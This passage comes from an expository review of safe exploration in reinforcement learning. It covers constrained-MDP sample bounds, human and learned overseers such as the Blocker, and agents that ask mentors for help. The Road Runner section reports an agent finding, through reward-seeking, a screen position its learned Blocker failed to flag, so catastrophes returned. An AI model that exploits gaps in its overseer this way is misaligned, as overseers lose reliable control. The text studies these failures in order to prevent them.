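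Yang, Zheng and Li's agent was in a similar position at the end of exploration, when further trials inside its feasible zone taught it nothing new. If a better safe action lies outside such a zone, the agent cannot reach it by learning more efficiently. The agent needs more prior knowledge, such as a tighter limit on how fast outcomes can change.

Small safe steps in every direction can be enough to start learning. Sridharan and Yoo show that if the constraint is $f^\top a \le b$ and every step of length up to $b$ is safe, an agent with linear losses can achieve regret of order $d\sqrt{T}/b$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Halving the length of the safe steps doubles this bound.

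### The price of zero violation in a simulator

An agent that must meet a strict safety limit needs more samples to learn, even when it practises in a perfect simulator where accidents are harmless. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) worked out how many samples an agent needs if it can try any action in any state as often as it likes and only its final policy has to be safe. A policy is safe if its discounted total of points is at least $b$, and the margin $\zeta$ is how far the safest possible policy's total exceeds $b$.

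The agent has to find a policy whose total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of samples is of order

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2} \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

The left expression applies if the policy's safety total may fall short of $b$ by up to $\varepsilon$, and it is the same as for an unconstrained problem. The right expression applies if no shortfall is allowed. Vaswani and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for this strict case, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

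With $\gamma = 0.99$, totals range from 0 to 100. For 100 states, 4 actions and $\varepsilon = 1$, the relaxed version takes about 400 million samples, ignoring constant factors. The strict version takes about 40 billion if the margin is 10 and 4 trillion if the margin is 1.

The extra samples are necessary because a small error in the safety estimate can make the best policy look unsafe, forcing the agent to choose one with much less reward. To keep that loss below $\varepsilon$, the agent must estimate safety to within about $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$. If the margin $\zeta$ is 1 instead of 10, the allowed error is 0.01 instead of 0.1, and this tenfold increase in precision takes a hundred times as many samples.

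Without any margin, recorded data cannot guarantee zero violation. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) proves that, for any algorithm that learns only from $N$ recorded samples, there is a problem in which the expected violation is at least of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ when $N$ is large. Four times as much data would only halve this minimum.

### What this means for separately learned hazards

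Learning about hazards separately from the task does not create information about them. A safety critic that has no information about two untried actions is in the same position as the agent choosing between Heaven and Hell. It can distinguish the two actions only by using information from accidents that happened at another time or place, or by relying on an assumption. Van Molle and colleagues' agent had its accidents during an earlier task, while SafeMDP assumes a safe region and SOOPER assumes a safe policy.

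Moving the accidents can still reduce their number. Suppose drones need 1,000 crashes to learn the hazards of a warehouse. Ten tasks would lead to 10,000 crashes if the drones started from scratch each time, but only 1,000 if they reused what they had learned. None of the impossibility results rules out this reduction. But it depends on the hazards staying the same, and the drones can't tell whether a new kind of hazard has appeared without either encountering it or getting information from elsewhere.

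An agent with a permanent veto also doesn't have to try everything, but it gives up asymptotic optimality. Karimpanal and colleagues' agent occasionally ignores its prior so that it can still try everything. For the cliff robot, this leaves a 0.125 percent risk of stepping off the edge on each move beside it, or a 71 percent chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 such moves. With a permanent veto, the robot would never step off the edge, but it would also never find out if someone had built a bridge there.

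## How much does asking for help change?

An agent that must choose between Heaven and Hell lacks one piece of information, which it can get from a mentor. A mentor is a person or trusted system that knows the environment and can tell the agent the right action. The agent can then learn from the mentor instead of from accidents. But a person's time is limited, so a practical agent has to ask less and less often as it learns, without becoming less safe.

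### A person at the controls

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried the most direct arrangement on three Atari games. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty each time. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the rest of training. This is a form of decoupled learning because the Blocker learns only which actions to forbid, not how to score.

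The researchers defined a catastrophe in Pong as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders as shooting one's own defensive barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

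An agent that was penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them never stopped causing catastrophes. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues measured how often a trained Pong agent still attempted the forbidden move. It did so about once in 80 episodes while it was learning, about once in 300 with learning switched off, and never when the randomness in its choices was also removed. The agent had been forgetting the danger as it learned other things, which is a reason to leave a veto in place permanently.

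Road Runner was harder. The player is a bird fleeing a coyote, and losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe. An agent can score more by dying and repeating that level than by moving on to the second. The first Blocker kept deaths low for most of 16 million frames. Then the agent discovered that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker did not recognise the danger, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. The agent found this gap by seeking reward; nobody had designed an attack on the Blocker. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. This cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. The agent still died about once every 10,000 frames.

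Saunders and colleagues estimated the cost in human time as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N,$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs per frame, $N$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of frames per catastrophe. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about four and a half hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days. The safer the agent already is, the longer a person has to watch to teach the Blocker anything.

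More recent systems need much less human intervention. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five real tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. A scheduler learns when to let the arm follow its own policy and when to hand control to one of two automatic helpers. One helper steers the arm back to a demonstrated path, and the other is a task-specific program built from simple movements. At intervals, the scheduler runs the policy unaided to measure how much it has improved. The rate of human intervention was 0.77 percent, compared with 54.03 percent for a standard method in which a person makes the corrections. The average success rate was also higher, at 89.67 percent compared with 83.67 percent.

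People had supplied much of this help in advance, through the demonstrations and the program, and a person could still take over in an emergency. The experiment also measured success at the task rather than catastrophes. It is good evidence that automation can save labour, but it does not show whether a learned overseer is safe enough where even one mistake would be unacceptable.

### Leaving exploration to the mentor

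A person who blocks actions has to recognise danger in someone else's plan. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one too complicated for the mentor to stumble into. Their theory therefore requires the mentor only to choose actions when asked.

Mentee, the agent proposed in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, never explores on its own. At each step, either a mentor chooses the action or Mentee takes the one with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. The theorem about the destruction of agents that try everything therefore does not apply to it.

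Mentee decides when to ask by estimating how much it would learn. It assigns probabilities to possible worlds and to possible mentor policies, and for each number of steps $m$ it calculates $V_m$, the amount by which it expects those probabilities to change if the mentor acts for $m$ steps. The probability of asking is a weighted average, over different values of $m$ and recent starting points, of

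$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}V_m\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that the designer sets. With $\eta = 0.1$ and an expected gain of half a bit per step, Mentee asks 5 percent of the time. Suppose it is considering only two worlds. If they are equally likely, finding out which is real is worth 1 bit. If one already has a probability of 99 percent, finding out is worth only 0.08 bits on average, so Mentee asks less.

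Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that the probability of Mentee asking for help falls to zero, because it starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. They also proved that Mentee eventually earns at least as much as its mentor. In a simulated 10-by-10 grid, each square held a permanent trap with probability 0.2. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help on about 7 percent of steps and earned more than the mentor. It also earned more than three agents that explored for themselves, which sooner or later fell into traps.

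But the proof covers only the safety of exploration. If Mentee wrongly concludes that a square is harmless, it may still enter that square without asking.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter close this gap with a pessimistic agent. It selects possible worlds, starting with the most likely, until the total probability it assigns them exceeds $\beta$. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case among those worlds.

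Suppose the factory robot with the red button assigns probabilities of 90, 7 and 3 percent to three worlds. Pressing the button is worth 0.8 in the first two and 0 in the third, where it destroys the factory. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 in all three. With $\beta = 0.95$, the robot considers only the first two worlds and presses the button. With $\beta = 0.98$, it must also consider the third, where pressing is worth 0, so it leaves the button alone.

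If every plan has a worst case of 0, the agent asks its mentor for help. It may also ask when it thinks the mentor could earn clearly more than its own cautious plan would. As with Mentee, the probability of asking falls to zero and the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event $E$, imagine a world that matches the real one exactly until $E$ happens and gives no reward from then on. As long as $E$ has not happened, no observation can count against this disaster world any more than against the real one. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent therefore keeps the disaster world on its list, and any action that causes $E$ has a worst case of 0. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time on its own is at least

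$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

where $w_E$ is the probability that the agent gave to the disaster world at the start. The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. They only need a set of possible worlds that includes the real one and is rich enough to include programs that could detect $E$.

The guarantee requires the agent to be extremely cautious. If $w_E$ is one in a thousand, a 99 percent guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99999$. Cohen and Hutter also acknowledge that no computer can run the agent except with a very simple set of possible worlds, and they offer it as a model for practical approximations.

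### Why occasional questions can fail

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, look for an agent that does not have to reason about every possible world. In their model, $\mu_t$ is the probability that the agent's action in round $t$ causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving all $T$ rounds is the product

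$$\mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \dots \times \mu_T.$$

The total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, has to shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows. An average risk that shrinks towards zero is not enough, because small risks add up over many rounds.

Access to a mentor does not guarantee that an agent can avoid catastrophe, even if the mentor never causes one. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the number of questions the agent asks grows more slowly than the number of rounds, any algorithm is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

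Suppose each round presents a random number between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions has no risk, and a coin toss has decided which. The other action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, so it takes the risky action about 450,000 times. Its chance of survival is about one in 77,000. The agent cannot learn from experience either, because in this model it sees only the mentor's answers and never the risks.

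### When an answer covers similar cases

In that example, an answer about one section doesn't help the agent predict the next. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy is learnable, which roughly means that an agent that hears the mentor's answers will make few wrong predictions in total. A separate coin toss for every section is not learnable, but a rule such as "operate if the spot is larger than a certain size" is, if the sizes that come up are not too concentrated at particular values.

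They also assume local generalization, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If $s$ is the present situation, $s'$ is an earlier one and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

$$|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))| \le L\,\lVert s - s'\rVert.$$

The left-hand side is the change in safety from using the old advice. For example, a 3-millimetre spot and a 3.1-millimetre spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If $L$ is 0.1 per millimetre, applying the advice for one spot to the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.01. The condition resembles the smoothness limit behind SafeMDP's certificates, but this agent does not need to know $L$.

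The algorithm has two parts. First, the agent uses an ordinary learning method to predict the mentor's action, and improves its predictions by occasionally asking for help at random. This limits how many mistakes it makes. Second, the agent finds the closest earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action. If that situation is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ away, the agent asks for help, which limits how much harm each mistake can do.

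Plaut and colleagues improved the bounds in their 2025 paper. If we ignore constants and logarithms, an agent facing a million rounds, with situations described by a single number and $L = 1$, sets $\varepsilon$ at 0.001 and makes about 32 mistakes. Each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so the total extra risk is at most about 3 percent, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

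### From survival to reward

An agent could avoid catastrophe and still do its task badly. The 2025 paper therefore extends the result to Markov decision processes in which actions can have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent. Regret here is how much worse the agent does than the mentor when each starts separately from the same point. An agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven has a large regret, even though it would still count as asymptotically optimal.

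The proof splits the regret into the loss from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same states and the loss from ending up in worse states. The survival result limits both because the algorithm never uses the risks $\mu_t$, so its guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, including ending up in states that the mentor would have avoided. If the agent is hardly more likely than the mentor to reach any such set of states, it also collects nearly as much reward. In the example, an extra risk of 3.2 percent over a million steps, each worth up to one point, allows a loss of about 32,000 points.

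In general, over $T$ steps with situations described by $n$ numbers, both the regret and the number of questions are at most of order

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

Both therefore grow more slowly than $T$, but only just when $n$ is large. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a situation | Questions in a million steps | Steps until the agent asks once per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
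| 1 | 32,000 | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 100,000 | $10^{12}$ |
| 4 | 250,000 | $10^{20}$ |
| 10 | 530,000 | $10^{44}$ |

When it takes ten numbers to describe a situation, the agent may have to ask for help on more than half of its first million steps, and it could still lose 530,000 points out of a million. A robot arm with six joints needs 12 numbers. The bound on the number of questions also contains the largest distance between situations, raised to the power $n$. If that distance is 2 and $n$ is 10, this factor is about 1,000, and the bound exceeds the number of steps.

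These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might need far fewer questions. The limits are high partly because the agent starts with no knowledge and learns only by asking. Plaut and colleagues suggest that recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions. They do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

### A mentor who is only sometimes right

If the agent only has to match its mentor, it has no guarantee of doing better. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) compares the agent with the best possible policy instead. Its guarantee requires an advisor who never enters a trap and who takes the best action with some minimum probability in every state. A surgeon who never does irreversible harm and has a one in ten chance of choosing the best technique in any situation would meet both conditions.

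The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor. It regularly picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before taking an action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor takes only safe ones. Otherwise the agent delegates the step to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does.

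With a discount factor that makes the agent look about a million steps ahead, the regret is on the order of 32,000 points, as in the one-dimensional case above, but the number of delegated steps is only on the order of 32. These figures leave out a factor that grows with the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, that factor is at least 1,000, which would raise the limit on regret to at least 32 million points, more than the million at stake. Kosoy's proof also requires a finite number of states, so it does not need a measure of similarity. Plaut and colleagues object that in the real world an agent hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice.

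### What the mentor must be able to do

All these guarantees depend on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent that matches the mentor may have the same chance. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where none exists, it may be better not to build the application. This is a reasonable demand in surgery or driving, where skilled people already do the work, but it is much harder to meet for a task that nobody has done before.

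The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts. The person watching Pong needed 0.8 seconds per frame, and in that time Wendl and colleagues' race car chooses 48 actions. An agent that cannot simply stop must also know how to wait safely for the answer, which requires already knowing something about the dangers.

Finally, the agent has to recognise when to ask. Plaut and colleagues' proof assumes that it can measure exactly how far a situation is from earlier ones, and that this distance reflects danger. They compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which does not exist. If the risk from a spot on an X-ray jumps at 3 millimetres, a measure based on size alone would place spots just below and just above that size close together, even though their risks are very different.

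Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested agents that could ask for help in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Agents trained on levels with the coin always at the far end tend to learn to run to the end, and miss the coin when it is elsewhere. Asking for help consistently improved their performance. But when the decision to ask relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. The researchers found that the internal state did not represent the coin. Running to the end had always earned the reward in training, so the agent had not needed to represent the coin, and it did not detect that a level with the coin in a new place was unfamiliar. A robot that learns only from its task reward could overlook a hazard in the same way, and so not ask for help with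 it.
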